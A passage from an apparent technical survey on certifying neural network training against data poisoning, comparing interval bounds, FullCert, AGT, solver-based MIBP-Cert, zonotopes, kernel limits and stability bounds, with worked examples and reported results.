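The bounds widen because the new box includes corners that no training run can reach. Each step multiplies the sum of the three parameters by 0.72, so after one step the sum is at most $3\times0.72=2.16$, but at the corner $(1.08,1.08,1.08)$ it is 3.24. The next step's bounds are computed from the whole box, including the unreachable corners, so the box grows by another factor of 1.08.

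We can compare this with two alternatives. The first follows the original cube exactly through all the steps and draws a box around the result only at the end. The second is the ordinary interval method, which bounds $H\theta$ first and then subtracts, so the radius grows by a factor of $1+0.1\times2.8=1.28$ per step.

| How we compute the bounds | Radius after 1 step | After 10 steps | After 100 steps |
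|---|---|---|---|
| Exact set, one box at the end | 1.08 | 1.19 | 0.49 |
| Exact step, new box after every step | 1.08 | 2.16 | 2,200 |
| Interval gradient, then subtraction | 1.28 | 11.8 | 5 × 10¹⁰ |

The bounds widen because each step replaces the set of reachable parameters with a box. A single box around the final set would loosen them only a little, which is a reason to bound several steps jointly, as some solver-based methods do.

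Researchers in reachability analysis, which studies the states that a changing system can reach, call this growth the wrapping effect. The standard example is a square that turns by 45 degrees at each step. An upright box around the turned square needs sides $\sqrt2$ times as long. After eight turns the square is back where it started, but if each new box is drawn around the previous box after it turns, the last one has sides 16 times as long as the square's. Training is also such a system. Its state is the parameters, which each batch changes. Sosnin and colleagues describe training as a non-linear dynamical system and relate their method to this literature. On a bowl-shaped loss, gradient descent squeezes the set along slanted axes rather than turning it, and an upright box fits the squeezed set just as badly.

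### When the box does shrink

For a quadratic loss, we can work out when a box shrinks. Let every parameter have radius $r$, and let the learning rate be small enough that $\alpha H_{ii}\le1$ for every $i$. The exact new radius of parameter $i$ is

$$r_i'=\Big(1-\alpha H_{ii}+\alpha\sum_{j\ne i}|H_{ij}|\Big)\,r.$$

This is smaller than $r$ exactly when

$$H_{ii}>\sum_{j\neq i}|H_{ij}|.$$

A symmetric matrix that meets this condition in every row is strictly diagonally dominant. In the example, the diagonal entry is 1 and the others in its row add up to 1.8, so the box grows. With two parameters and the same entries, the diagonal entry of 1 exceeds the single off-diagonal entry of 0.9, and the box shrinks by 1% per step. A smaller learning rate would slow the growth in the three-parameter case but not reverse it, because $\alpha$ cancels out of the condition.

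Boxes with unequal sides do not help in this example, because the length of the shortest side still grows by at least 8% per step. A box aligned with the bowl's axes would shrink, but in a neural network those axes change during training.

Diagonal dominance is probably rare in neural networks because each row of the Hessian has so many entries. A network with 11 inputs, 50 hidden units and one output has 651 parameters, including biases. For the box to shrink, the 650 off-diagonal entries in a row must average less than $1/650$ of the diagonal entry in absolute value. Linear models can fail the condition too, because with squared error $H_{ij}$ is proportional to the average product of features $i$ and $j$, which is large when the features are neighbouring pixels.

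Any two runs on the bowl still get closer at every step, and bounds based on algorithmic stability use this contraction directly. A box gives only a range for each parameter, so it can't represent the contraction.

### FullCert's convergence analysis

Lorenz and colleagues studied when training with bounds converges, assuming gradient descent on the full dataset, a convex loss with a single optimum $\theta^*$, bounded gradients and a decreasing learning rate. They first considered an ideal certifier that keeps exactly the set of reachable parameters. It converges if and only if ordinary gradient descent converges on every dataset the attacker could produce, so its convergence would prove that no allowed attack can stop training from converging. In the three-parameter example, computing each step exactly did not give such a certifier, because the box added unreachable points between steps.

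For a practical certifier, Lorenz and colleagues adapt a proof by Léon Bottou that follows the squared distance to the optimum, $h_t=(\theta_t-\theta^*)^2$. With $J$ for the training loss, one step changes it by

$$h_{t+1}-h_t=-2\alpha_t(\theta_t-\theta^*)\nabla J(\theta_t)+\alpha_t^2\big(\nabla J(\theta_t)\big)^2.$$

The assumptions on the gradients and the learning rate limit the second term. The first term must be negative, so the product $(\theta_t-\theta^*)\nabla J(\theta_t)$ must be positive. The product is positive for a single value of $\theta_t$, because the gradient is positive above the optimum and negative below it. The same is true of an interval that lies entirely on one side of the optimum.

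The argument fails once the interval contains the optimum. Suppose $\theta^*=0$, the gradient is $\theta$ and the interval is $[-0.1,0.1]$. Interval arithmetic then bounds the product of the parameter and the gradient by $[-0.01,0.01]$, although $\theta\cdot\theta$ cannot be negative. The negative values come from multiplying a parameter on one side of the optimum by a gradient computed on the other side. Lorenz and colleagues conclude that the algorithm starts to diverge at this point.

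The one-parameter example illustrates the turning point. Let the clean $x$ be 0, let $\epsilon=0.001$, and start from $\theta=1$. Depending on the attack, the optimum lies in $[-0.001,0.001]$. The upper end of the parameter interval moves by

$$\theta_U\leftarrow\theta_U-0.1(\theta_L-0.001),$$

so it falls only while the lower end is above 0.001. The interval reaches the possible optima at step 35, when its upper end is at 0.052. From then on, the upper end rises. At step 73 it passes 1, where training started, and at step 100 it is 13.8. The interval gets wider at every step, but the guarantee about the distance to the optimum improves until step 35 and then gets worse. The best time to stop training is therefore well before the clean model has settled.

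In general, the overlap begins at the first step $t$ for which

$$\Big(\frac{1+\alpha}{1-\alpha}\Big)^t\ge\frac{d}{\epsilon},$$

where $d$ is the initial distance to the clean optimum and $\alpha<1$. Since $t$ depends on the logarithm of $d/\epsilon$, making the attack ten times weaker delays the overlap by only 11 or 12 steps when $\alpha=0.1$. This may be why FullCert's experiments use such tiny changes to the data.

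### Few steps or small steps

Lorenz and colleagues draw two practical conclusions from their analysis. The first is that fewer steps give more precise bounds, which follows directly from the recursion. The second is that a small learning rate helps, because the parameters then approach the optimum slowly and the interval does not include it too early. I don't think the second follows, at least if a smaller learning rate means taking more steps to make the same progress. In the one-parameter example, the smaller rates do worse:

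| Learning rate | First step at which the interval reaches the possible optima | Upper end of the interval at that step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 346 | 0.061 |
| 0.1 | 35 | 0.052 |
| 0.5 | 7 | 0.024 |

A small learning rate delays the overlap but also slows training. A larger one makes more progress for the same growth in the bounds, unless it is so large that training becomes unstable.

The experiments in the FullCert paper do not favour small steps either. On the Two-Moons dataset (points in the plane that form two interleaved half circles), with changes of up to $\epsilon = 0.01$, Lorenz and colleagues obtained certified accuracies of 71% with learning rates of 0.01 and 0.1, 75% with 1, 74% with 5 and 72% with 10. They attribute the improvement at higher rates to faster convergence, because fewer steps accumulate less over-approximation. The experiment shows that the method works with large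 steps, but not that large steps are better, since the differences are small compared with the standard deviation of 11.2 points between seeds at the same $\epsilon$.

### A floor under replacement attacks

When the attacker may replace examples, the bounds widen by a minimum amount at every step, however precisely we bound the clean gradients. Under the replacement rule, the $n$ inserted gradients alone make the interval for the average gradient at least $2n\kappa/b$ wide. The update multiplies this width by $\alpha$ and adds it to the parameter's width, so after $T$ steps

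$$\theta_U-\theta_L\ge\frac{2\alpha Tn\kappa}{b}.$$

This floor applies to every parameter and does not depend on the architecture. With a learning rate of 0.02, 205 steps and 100 replacements in each batch of 10,000, the floor is $0.082\kappa$. Twenty passes through the same data would raise it to $1.64\kappa$. If the learning rate changes during training, the sum of the learning rates over all steps replaces $\alpha T$.

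Clipping also limits how far clean training can move a parameter, to at most $\alpha T\kappa$. The floor is therefore a fraction $2n/b$ of the greatest possible movement, or 2% in this case. But clean parameters usually settle down while the floor continues to rise, so the floor grows relative to how far the parameters have actually moved.

Whether the floor reflects real danger depends on the loss. If all clean examples have the same constant gradient, an attacker who can replace $n$ examples in every batch really can produce this width. With the loss $\tfrac12(\theta-x)^2$ and identical clean examples, the clean gradients push back as the parameter moves away from $x$. The attack and the clean data balance when

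$$(b-n)\,|\theta-x|=n\kappa,$$

so the true width never exceeds $2n\kappa/(b-n)$. The floor passes this limit once $\alpha T$ exceeds $b/(b-n)$, which is close to 1 when the attacker controls a small part of the batch. With a learning rate of 0.1, that takes about ten steps.

For a fixed number of passes through $N$ examples, $T$ is proportional to $N/b$. Doubling the batch size then halves both the attacker's share of each batch and the number of steps, so the floor falls to a quarter of its value. But the model also gets half as many updates to learn from.

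### Measurements on household electricity use

To study the widening, Sosnin and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer of 50 units on the household electricity data, using batches of 10,000. They tracked the bounds on its test-set mean squared error during training. The bounds were looser when the attacker could change more examples, or change inputs or labels by larger amounts.

Further experiments varied the training settings while keeping the attack fixed. The attack could change the inputs of 100 examples per batch by up to 0.01. Larger batches tightened the bounds because the same 100 poisoned examples made up a smaller share of each batch. With a higher learning rate, the model learned faster, but the bounds also loosened faster. Wider and deeper networks had looser bounds. The wrapping effect would cause this, since more parameters mean more off-diagonal entries in each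 row of the Hessian, but so would the looser gradient intervals of larger networks.

The learning-rate schedule probably matters a great deal here. The rate decays as $0.02/(1+0.2t)$. If $t$ counts training steps, the natural reading for a single-epoch run, the rates over the 205 steps add up to about 0.38, compared with 4.1 without decay. In the one-parameter model, the initial uncertainty would grow by a factor of 1.5 with decay and 58 without it. Most of the favourable result would then come from the small sum of the learning rates, and only a small part from the bounding method.

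Sosnin and colleagues also ran attacks to see how much of the bounds' width an attacker could use. In one, the attacker could change the inputs of 2,000 examples per batch by up to 0.02 to push selected parameters in particular directions. The poisoned runs stayed close to the clean one, and the bounds covered a wider range of values than those runs reached. In another, the attacker tried to stop the model from learning the correct answer for a target input by replacing examples with copies of that input under random labels. The target's loss stayed within the bounds, and none of the attacks came close to reaching them.

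These gaps may overstate the over-approximation, because both attacks chose which examples to poison at random and a better attack might get closer to the bounds. The true worst case lies between the strongest known attack and the bound, but nobody has calculated where for a network of this size.

Sosnin and colleagues generally advise using larger batches or fewer epochs than usual, and their own experiments ran for one to three epochs each. In an extreme case, they trained on handwritten digits for only three steps, with a learning rate that started at 5 to make progress in so few steps.

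### Measurements with FullCert

The problem is harder for FullCert because the attacker may change every training example. Lorenz and colleagues trained three-layer networks from scratch in batches of 100 for at most 100 epochs. That is up to 1,000 steps on the 1,000 points of Two-Moons and nearly 10,000 on the 9,831 images of the digits 1 and 7. These runs reached certified accuracies of 75% and 60%, respectively.

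Pretraining on clean examples raised these figures, and the closer it brought a model to its final accuracy, the higher the model's certified accuracy at the end. This is consistent with the recursion, because clean pretraining moves the model nearer to the optimum without widening the bounds, so the model needs fewer of the steps that widen them. Models pretrained to the optimum ended with certified accuracy close to their pretrained accuracy and gained little from further training with bounds.

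Allowing larger changes to the data lowered certified accuracy, as the one-parameter example predicts. Two-layer networks on Two-Moons averaged 82.2% certified accuracy over ten seeds when the attacker could move each feature by 0.001. At 0.1 the average was 36.7%, below the 50% that guessing would achieve on two equally common classes, with a standard deviation of 14.8 points. Lorenz and colleagues report that some runs with large changes failed to converge, depending on the starting parameters. In the one-parameter example, raising $\epsilon$ from 0.001 to 0.1 moves the overlap from step 35 to step 12, when the upper end of the interval is still at 0.5.

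Batch size made almost no difference to FullCert. Certified accuracy was 72.5% with batches of 50 and 100, and 70.5% with batches of 500 and 1,000. Large batches help AGT by diluting the poisoned examples with clean ones, which is impossible if every example is poisoned.

The effect of network size is less clear. Certified accuracy was 71.5% with 10 hidden units per layer, 72.5% with 20, 79% with 30 and 63% with 40. Lorenz and colleagues interpret this as larger models helping until over-approximation outweighs the benefit. They may be right, but results differ so much between seeds that the pattern could also be due to chance.

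These runs were short because the bounds from a much longer run would have been too wide to certify anything. Computing time would have allowed a longer run. Training with bounds took 7.6 seconds for 100 epochs on Two-Moons, compared with 0.5 seconds for ordinary training in PyTorch, and 2 seconds per epoch on the digits, compared with 0.38.

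## Tighter bounds from solvers and richer shapes

Boxes widen because interval training discards the relations between quantities, such as the fact that a parameter and its gradient come from the same run. An optimisation solver can keep these relations. Sosnin and colleagues write the whole training run as a system of equations and inequalities in which the attacker's choices are unknowns. They then use a solver to find the smallest and largest values each final parameter can take.

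### A training run as one program

The result is a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some unknowns must be whole numbers. Each training example $i$ gets a binary variable $s_i$, which is 1 if the attacker changes that example and 0 otherwise. For bounded changes with labels 0 and 1, the constraints are

$$x_i-\epsilon s_i\le\tilde x_i\le x_i+\epsilon s_i,\qquad y_i(1-s_i)\le\tilde y_i\le y_i(1-s_i)+s_i,\qquad \sum_i s_i\le n.$$

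If $s_i=0$, these constraints force the example to keep its original input and label. If $s_i=1$, the input may move by up to $\epsilon$ and the label may be 0 or 1. Because $s_i$ is a single variable for the whole run, the attacker has to poison the same examples in every epoch, which the interval rules do not enforce.

Each ReLU needs a binary variable $a$ for every example at every step. If its input $\hat z$ lies between $l<0$ and $u>0$, the output $z$ satisfies

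$$z\ge\hat z,\qquad z\le\hat z-l(1-a),\qquad 0\le z\le ua.$$

Setting $a=1$ gives $z=\hat z$, and setting $a=0$ gives $z=0$. The variable $a$ is also the slope of the ReLU, so the backward pass reuses it. (The AGT paper prints the middle constraint as $z\le\hat z-Ma$ for a large constant $M$, which no active unit can satisfy. This is probably a misprint.)

The weights are unknown too, so every layer multiplies unknown weights by unknown activations, which makes the constraints quadratic. The program contains a copy of all the parameters for each step, and the update rule links consecutive copies. Squared error and hinge loss fit this format exactly, but cross-entropy does not.

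The solver bounds each final parameter by minimising and maximising it, which takes two programs per parameter. It uses branch and bound, which first solves an easier version of the problem, then splits the problem into cases (such as $a=0$ and $a=1$) and discards any case that cannot beat the best solution so far. If the solver runs out of time, the limit it has proved by then is still sound, but looser than the true answer.

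For a network with $L$ layers of $W$ units, trained for $T$ steps on batches of $B$ examples, the number of binary variables is proportional to $WLBT+N$, where $N$ is the size of the dataset. Sosnin and colleagues trained a network with 50 hidden units on household electricity data for 205 steps, with batches of 10,000. Its ReLUs alone would need about 100 million binary variables.

### Relaxing the hard parts

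One way to make the program easier is to replace a product $c=ab$ with linear inequalities. If $a\ge a_L$ and $b\ge b_L$, then $(a-a_L)(b-b_L)$ cannot be negative, and multiplying it out gives

$$c\ge a_Lb+ab_L-a_Lb_L.$$

The other combinations of endpoints give three more inequalities:

$$c\ge a_Ub+ab_U-a_Ub_U,\qquad c\le a_Lb+ab_U-a_Lb_U,\qquad c\le a_Ub+ab_L-a_Ub_L.$$

Together they form the McCormick envelope, the tightest convex region around the product when $a$ and $b$ vary freely between their limits.

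The envelope works well on the small network from the worked example. There, the gradient for $w_2$ is the loss derivative $x-2$ times the activation $x$, with $x$ in $[0.9,1.1]$. Interval arithmetic gave $[-1.21,-0.81]$, and the true range is $[-1,-0.99]$. Substituting $a=x-2$ and $b=x$ into the envelope gives

$$c\ge-0.2x-0.81,\qquad c\ge0.2x-1.21,\qquad c\le-0.99.$$

The two lower limits cross at $x=1$, where both equal $-1.01$, so the linear program returns $[-1.01,-0.99]$. This range is 20 times narrower than the interval bound and twice as wide as the true range. It is narrower than the interval bound because the linear program treats $x$ as the same variable in both factors.

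Another relaxation lets binary variables take any value between 0 and 1. The attacker may then half-flip two labels instead of flipping one. For a ReLU, the largest possible output then lies on the upper line that CROWN uses. The size of the error depends on the limits $l$ and $u$ on the input $\hat z$. With $\hat z=-1$ and limits of $\pm2$, the relaxed output can reach 0.5, while the true output is 0. With limits of $\pm10$, it can reach 4.5. Sosnin and colleagues compute these limits with interval arithmetic, so loose intervals still loosen the bounds from a relaxed program.

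Relaxing the products also makes the program larger, because every weight needs a separate product variable for each example in the batch. The number of continuous variables grows with $W^2LBT$, while the $W^2$ term in the exact version does not depend on the batch size.

### Windows of a few steps

A solver can also handle the run in windows of $w$ steps. It solves a program that covers the first window, draws a box around the resulting parameters, and starts the next program from that box. Each program keeps every relation between the steps in its window, but the box discards the relations between parameters, and the attacker may choose different examples to poison in the next window. Sosnin and colleagues also describe overlapping windows, which recompute some steps to recover part of the lost information.

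### The half-moons test

To measure how much each simplification loosens the bounds, Sosnin and colleagues trained a linear model on 128 points from two interleaved half-moons. Cubic polynomial features of the two coordinates gave the model 10 parameters. They trained for 14 steps with the hinge loss, batches of 64 and a learning rate of 5. The attacker could flip one label. The table gives the total width of the 10 parameter intervals, with the running time in seconds in brackets.

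| Steps per window | IBP | Both relaxed | Binaries relaxed | Products relaxed | Exact program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 339.7 (2.2) | 311.3 (66) | 296.4 (4,418) | 207.5 (355) | 198.5 (290) |
| 3 | – | 275.4 (60) | 244.8 (28,954) | 78.2 (37,849) | 79.0 (54,192) |
| 5 | – | 243.7 (86) | 233.5 (30,689) | 55.8 (58,724) | 52.2 (54,634) |
| 7 | – | 228.5 (105) | 220.7 (25,170) | 65.5 (66,705) | 65.1 (67,847) |
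| 14 | – | 207.7 (157) | 201.9 (33,157) | 16.6 (9,020) | 15.3 (3,240) |

Over the whole run, the exact program gives intervals 22 times narrower than IBP, but takes almost 1,500 times as long. Solving each step exactly and drawing a new box after it removes only 42% of IBP's width. Most of the excess width in this example therefore comes from the boxes between steps and from letting the attacker flip a different label at each step.

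Relaxing the products raises the total width for the full run only from 15.3 to 16.6, while relaxing the binary variables raises it to 201.9. The second increase is probably so large because the hinge loss switches each example's gradient on or off. With a relaxed switch, the gradient can take any value in between, separately for each example at each step.

Sosnin and colleagues checked the exact bounds by flipping each label in turn and retraining. For every parameter, some flip reached the lower limit and another reached the upper limit, so no narrower intervals are possible.

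The exact results do not improve steadily as the windows get longer. The total width is 52.2 with windows of five steps and 65.1 with windows of seven. This is partly due to the solver's time limit of 3,600 seconds per program. The solver must have run out of time on some of the three-step programs, because the exact program gave a wider result there than the same program with relaxed products, which cannot happen if every exact solve finishes.

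The seven-step run fits this explanation too. It has two windows of 20 programs each (a minimum and a maximum for each of 10 parameters). If the solver ran the programs one after another, and nearly all those in the later window reached the limit, the run would take close to 72,000 seconds. The reported time is 67,847 seconds. The full run took 3,240 seconds, which is less than the limit for a single program, so none of its programs timed out.

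The full 14-step run is easier to solve than a later seven-step window because it starts from known parameters. Once the solver chooses which label to flip, ordinary arithmetic determines everything else, so there are only 129 cases, including no flip. A later window starts from a ten-dimensional box, which the solver must also search.

Even without a time limit, five-step windows could give tighter bounds than seven-step ones. The five-step run draws boxes after steps 5 and 10, and the seven-step run draws one after step 7. Neither set of boundaries contains the other, so neither run is a relaxation of the other. If the solver finishes, replacing one-step windows with longer ones never loosens the bounds, because it removes boxes without adding new ones.

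The full program's speed probably depends on this particular attack. With one flip, retraining 129 small models is much faster than using a solver. A solver becomes useful when the attacker has a continuum of choices, as with small changes to the inputs, or when the budget allows too many cases to check one by one. The program then has far more to search than 129 cases, so the 3,240 seconds are a poor guide to how long it would take.

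### Exact certification of the whole pipeline

Exact intervals still form a box, and the box contains combinations of parameter values that no single flip produces. On the half-moons, Sosnin and colleagues found a small gap between the region where they could certify predictions and the region that flips could not affect. In their 2026 paper on exact certification, they remove this gap by putting the test inputs in the same program as training. The program computes each test prediction from the final parameters and represents the predicted class with a binary variable, and the solver maximises the number of mistakes.

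Every feasible solution to this program is a real attack, and every bound the solver proves is a certificate. When the best attack found matches the proven bound, the answer is exact. The program covers all the test inputs together, so the result doesn't assume a different worst attack for each one. But it applies to only one attack goal and one test set, so new inputs need a new solve. Parameter bounds are looser but work for any input.

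The paper uses a single linear layer in every experiment:

| Dataset | Training examples | Test examples | Features | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris, two flower species | 80 | 20 | 4 | replace 8 examples |
| Diabetes, disease progression | 320 | 89 | 10 | change 50 labels by up to 0.5 |
| Half-moons | 100 | 40 | 9, after expansion | flip labels |

Each solve could use eight processor threads for up to an hour. On the half-moons, the solver proved it had found the worst attack for up to five flips. With six or more, it ran out of time and returned a sound bound instead. On the diabetes data, the optimal attack made the training loss oscillate, so training never settled.

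Several additions speed up the search. A separate routine swaps a few poisoned labels for clean ones, retrains the resulting models in batches on a GPU, and passes any stronger attack to the solver. Sosnin and colleagues note that for budgets of about four flips or fewer, this routine can try every possibility. With 100 labels there are about 3.9 million ways to flip four, so some of the exact results for half-moons may come from exhaustive retraining rather than the solver. Other additions tighten the limits on the test outputs and keep the loose limits for inserted examples away from the clean ones. On Iris these helped the solver prove its limit faster but did little to find better attacks.

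Sosnin and colleagues report that existing incomplete methods certified 0% test accuracy in all these settings, and they attribute this to the small datasets. Exact methods are therefore most useful on small datasets, where interval methods are weakest and a solver can handle the data.

Like the other certificates, the exact answer holds only for one random seed and fixed training settings. The solver works with rounded numbers and stops within a small tolerance of the optimum. The paper gives the derivative of the hinge loss as $-2\tilde yh$, where $h$ is 1 if the loss is active. This would make the gradient zero for every class 0 example, so an implementation needs $(1-2\tilde y)h$ instead.

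### One exact step at a time

A program for a whole run grows with the number of steps. *MIBP-Cert* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2024), originally called BiCert, avoids this growth by solving each step exactly and then drawing a box around the new parameters. Each step's program includes the update $\theta-\alpha g$, so the solver treats the parameter being updated and the parameter that determines the gradient as the same variable. In the one-parameter example, this gives the true update $0.9\,\theta+0.1\,x$, and the interval can shrink.

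Lorenz and colleagues argue that this fixes the divergence they had found in FullCert. For a convex loss, a gradient step moves every point in the box closer to every possible optimum, apart from a small term that depends on the learning rate, so they conclude that training remains stable. But the argument does not account for the new box they draw after each step. The three-parameter bowl is convex, but its box still grew by 8% per step even with exact updates.

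Lorenz and colleagues report seeing no divergence in practice. Their Two-Moons models typically trained for 5 to 10 epochs on 100 points with a batch size of 100, which is 5 to 10 steps. A box that grows by 8% per step would little more than double in 10 steps, so these runs were too short to rule out slow growth.

The tighter steps help when the attacker can make larger changes. The table shows average certified accuracy on Two-Moons when the attacker may change every feature of every training example by up to the given amount.

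| Largest change | AGT with intervals and CROWN | FullCert | MIBP-Cert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 83.8% | 83.9% | 83.3% |
| 0.001 | 82.3% | 82.2% | 82.0% |
| 0.01 | 69.0% | 71.5% | 81.4% |

Lorenz and colleagues retrained the AGT models in a matching setup but copied the FullCert figures from the earlier paper, which used 1,000 training points. The comparison with AGT is therefore more reliable than the one with FullCert.

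They also claim that MIBP-Cert varies much less between random seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.05 or 0.06 compared with FullCert's 3.6 to 11.2. The units probably differ. Accuracy on 200 test points can change only in steps of half a percentage point, so with ten seeds the smallest possible non-zero standard deviation is about 0.15 points, more than either figure reported for MIBP-Cert. If 0.05 is a fraction, it means five percentage points, and MIBP-Cert would be about as variable as FullCert for small changes and about half as variable for changes of 0.01.

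MIBP-Cert also certified more than FullCert on small datasets from the UCI repository. On two species of iris, with changes of up to 0.1 to standardised features, it certified all 25 test flowers, while FullCert certified 88%. On breast cancer data with 30 features, its certified accuracy was 94% with changes of 0.001, compared with 83% for FullCert. With changes of 0.01, these figures fell to 51% and 38%.

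The solver accepts more detailed descriptions of what may be wrong with the data. Lorenz and colleagues used a health survey of 714 adults over 50, in which some people had left answers blank and others may have described their health too favourably. For mental health, they assumed that each reported level, except the lowest, was either correct or one step better than the true level. The model predicted how often a person visited the doctor, and its predictions for 91.5% of the test respondents stayed the same whatever the true answers were. An interval of width $\epsilon$ cannot represent this rule, which allows exactly two categories and nothing in between.

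The solver must solve two programs per parameter at every step, or 204 for a network with 20 hidden units and 102 parameters. At the smallest perturbation on Two-Moons, an epoch took 19 seconds with MIBP-Cert and 0.04 seconds with intervals and CROWN. In a separate test at $\epsilon=0.01$, one epoch took 4.8 seconds with 102 parameters and 27.7 seconds with 152. Lorenz and colleagues describe training time as roughly following the number of parameters, but in this test an epoch took almost six times as long with about 50% more parameters. Larger perturbations also make the search harder. With batches of 100, the solver explored 116 branches in the first two steps at $\epsilon=0.01$ and 174,552 at $\epsilon=0.1$.

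### Polytopes and zonotopes

Instead of a box, a method can pass on a polytope, a region bounded by flat faces, $\{\theta : A\theta\le c\}$, which can preserve relations between parameters that a box loses. Sosnin and colleagues propose choosing the direction of each face in advance and using the solver to find how far the reachable set extends in that direction. In the earlier removal example with two parameters, the box contained the point $(0.367,0.367)$, but no removal could raise the sum of the two averages above 0.567. Adding this limit as a face excludes this unreachable point.

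Each face takes one optimization program to compute. A box for 10 parameters needs 20 programs, and adding limits on the sum and difference of every pair needs another 180. Sosnin and colleagues describe polytopes, but all their half-moons results use intervals.

A zonotope stores the relations in a different way. It writes the parameters as

$$\theta=c+\sum_j g_j e_j,\qquad e_j\in[-1,1],$$

where $c$ is the centre, each $g_j$ is a fixed vector, and the symbols $e_j$ stand for the unknowns. If the same symbol appears in two parameters, they vary together. Adding zonotopes and multiplying them by known matrices are exact, because the coefficients of each symbol simply combine.

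This removes both kinds of widening in the quadratic examples. In the one-parameter case, we write the training number as $x=\epsilon e$. The parameter and its gradient then share the symbol $e$, so subtraction cancels part of it and the radius matches its true value. For the three-parameter bowl, we start from $\theta=(e_1,e_2,e_3)$ and multiply by $I-0.1H$ at every step. The zonotope matches the shrinking set exactly, so the radius after 100 steps is 0.49 instead of 2,200.

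Products of unknowns are harder to handle because they are not linear. In the worked example, writing $x=1+0.1e$ turns the gradient $x^2-2x$ into $-1+0.01e^2$. The terms in $e$ cancel, but the $e^2$ term remains. Since $e^2$ lies in $[0,1]$, we can replace it with $0.5+0.5e'$, where $e'$ is a new symbol. This gives $[-1,-0.99]$, which is exact here, but $e'$ is no longer linked to $e$, so later steps cannot cancel terms in one against terms in the other.

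*Learning from Uncertain Data* (Zhu, Feng and colleagues, 2024) applies zonotopes to linear regression trained by gradient descent on data with missing or wrong values. Zhu and colleagues claim to be the first to use zonotopes for robustness to changes in the training data. If the features are uncertain, the gradient multiplies uncertain data by uncertain weights, so the powers of the symbols rise with every step. Keeping every term gives an exact result, but the number of terms grows exponentially. The method therefore replaces the products with new symbols, as above, and merges symbols to keep the total small.

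These approximations can bring back the divergence. Zhu and colleagues show a real example in which the zonotope keeps growing even though a finite zonotope contains every optimal model. They solve this by merging the symbols in a way that gives the process a fixed point, a set of models that another step of gradient descent leaves unchanged. For ridge regression, which adds a penalty on large weights, they derive a formula for this fixed point. Their system, ZORRO, can then compute the range of predictions the possible models would make.

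The fixed point contains the best model for every possible dataset, but it need not contain early-stopped models. In the one-parameter example with $\epsilon=0.001$, starting from $\theta=1$, the clean parameter after 20 steps is 0.12, far outside the range of possible optima, $[-0.001,0.001]$. We would have to follow the zonotope step by step to certify an early-stopped model.

A zonotope also lets all of its symbols vary at once, so it cannot directly enforce a budget of $n$ examples. It suits attacks that change every example slightly, or datasets with errors in known places. Extending the method to a neural network would add a new symbol at each step, for each example, for every ReLU that could be either on or off, so it would require much more merging than linear regression does.

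### The kernel limit of very wide networks

If a network is wide enough, it may be possible to skip the training steps altogether. Near the starting parameters $\theta^{(0)}$, a network's output is approximately

$$f(x,\theta)\approx f(x,\theta^{(0)})+\nabla_\theta f(x,\theta^{(0)})^\top(\theta-\theta^{(0)}).$$

The approximation is linear in the parameters. With a suitable scaling of the weights, it becomes exact as the width goes to infinity, because each weight moves so little. In this limit, training depends on the network only through the neural tangent kernel, $k(x,x')=\nabla_\theta f(x,\theta^{(0)})^\top\nabla_\theta f(x',\theta^{(0)})$, which measures how much a gradient step on one input changes the output on another and stays constant throughout training.

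Suppose we train such a network to convergence with squared error and ignore its initial output. If $K$ is the matrix of kernel values between the training examples, and we can invert it, the prediction is

$$f(x)=k(x,X)\,K^{-1}y=\sum_i c_i\,y_i.$$

The coefficients $c_i$ depend on the inputs but not on the labels. With labels of $+1$ and $-1$, flipping label $i$ changes the prediction by $-2c_iy_i$, so the worst attack flips the labels with the largest products $c_iy_i$. If these products are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and $-0.1$, the prediction is 0.9. The worst single flip reduces it to 0.1 and the worst two reduce it to $-0.5$, so one flip cannot change the predicted class but two can. With the hinge loss, the coefficients depend on the labels, and finding the worst attack again becomes an optimisation problem.

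The calculation doesn't follow a training trajectory, so looseness in the bounds doesn't accumulate over the steps. The exact version of EnsembleCert relies on this limit. Sosnin and colleagues also cite exact certificates of this kind for graph neural networks under label poisoning.

The limit assumes infinite width, and an initialisation and learning rate that keep the network in the linear regime. The formula above also assumes training to convergence. Because the kernel never changes, the limiting network, unlike practical networks, does not learn new features from the data. Label attacks are the easiest case because the labels do not affect the kernel, whereas a poisoned input changes $k(x,X)$ and $K$.

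Sosnin and colleagues write that the kernel approximation may make the guarantees incomplete for networks of finite width. The guarantees could even be false for these networks. If a finite network differs from its kernel limit, an attack could change the network's prediction without changing the kernel's. To rule this out, the certificate would have to include a proven bound on the difference between the two.

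## Bounds from the algorithmic stability of gradient descent

A clean training run and a poisoned one start from the same parameters and move apart only because some of their examples differ. We can track one number, the distance between the two runs, instead of a set of parameters. If that distance never exceeds $r$, every model the attacker could produce lies within $r$ of the clean model. This approach predates AGT and FullCert and comes from research into why trained models do well on unseen data. Hardt, Recht and Singer (2015) showed in *Train faster, generalize better* that replacing one training example changes the result of gradient descent very little if training is short enough. With small changes, their argument also bounds the effect of poisoning.

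### The distance between two runs

Suppose the attacker replaces $k$ of the $N$ training examples, where $k$ is at most the budget $n$, and training uses the whole dataset at every step. Let $F$ be the average loss on the clean data and $\tilde F$ the average loss on the poisoned data. Write $\theta_t$ and $\tilde\theta_t$ for the parameters of the two runs, $d_t=\|\theta_t-\tilde\theta_t\|_2$ for their distance, and $G(\theta)=\theta-\alpha\nabla F(\theta)$ for a clean step. Adding and subtracting the clean gradient at $\tilde\theta_t$ gives

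$$d_{t+1}\;\le\;\|G(\theta_t)-G(\tilde\theta_t)\|+\alpha\,\|\nabla F(\tilde\theta_t)-\nabla\tilde F(\tilde\theta_t)\|.$$

The last term compares two averages that differ in $k$ examples. If no example's gradient is longer than $L$, replacing one example changes the sum of the gradients by at most $2L$, so this term is at most $2\alpha Lk/N$.

The other term depends on whether a clean step pushes two points apart. Let the loss be $\beta$-smooth, which means that the gradients at two points differ by at most $\beta$ times the distance between the points. A step then multiplies the distance by at most $1+\alpha\beta$. Convexity improves this factor. With $g=\nabla F(v)-\nabla F(w)$,

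$$\|G(v)-G(w)\|^2=\|v-w\|^2-2\alpha\langle g,v-w\rangle+\alpha^2\|g\|^2.$$

For a convex $\beta$-smooth loss, $\langle g,v-w\rangle\ge\|g\|^2/\beta$, so a gradient step cannot increase the distance if $\alpha\le2/\beta$. If the loss is also $\gamma$-strongly convex and $\alpha\le1/\beta$, each step multiplies the distance by at most $1-\alpha\gamma$. Strongly convex means that the loss curves upwards at least as much as $\tfrac{\gamma}{2}\|\theta\|^2$ in every direction.

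Starting from $d_0=0$ and adding up the steps, we get

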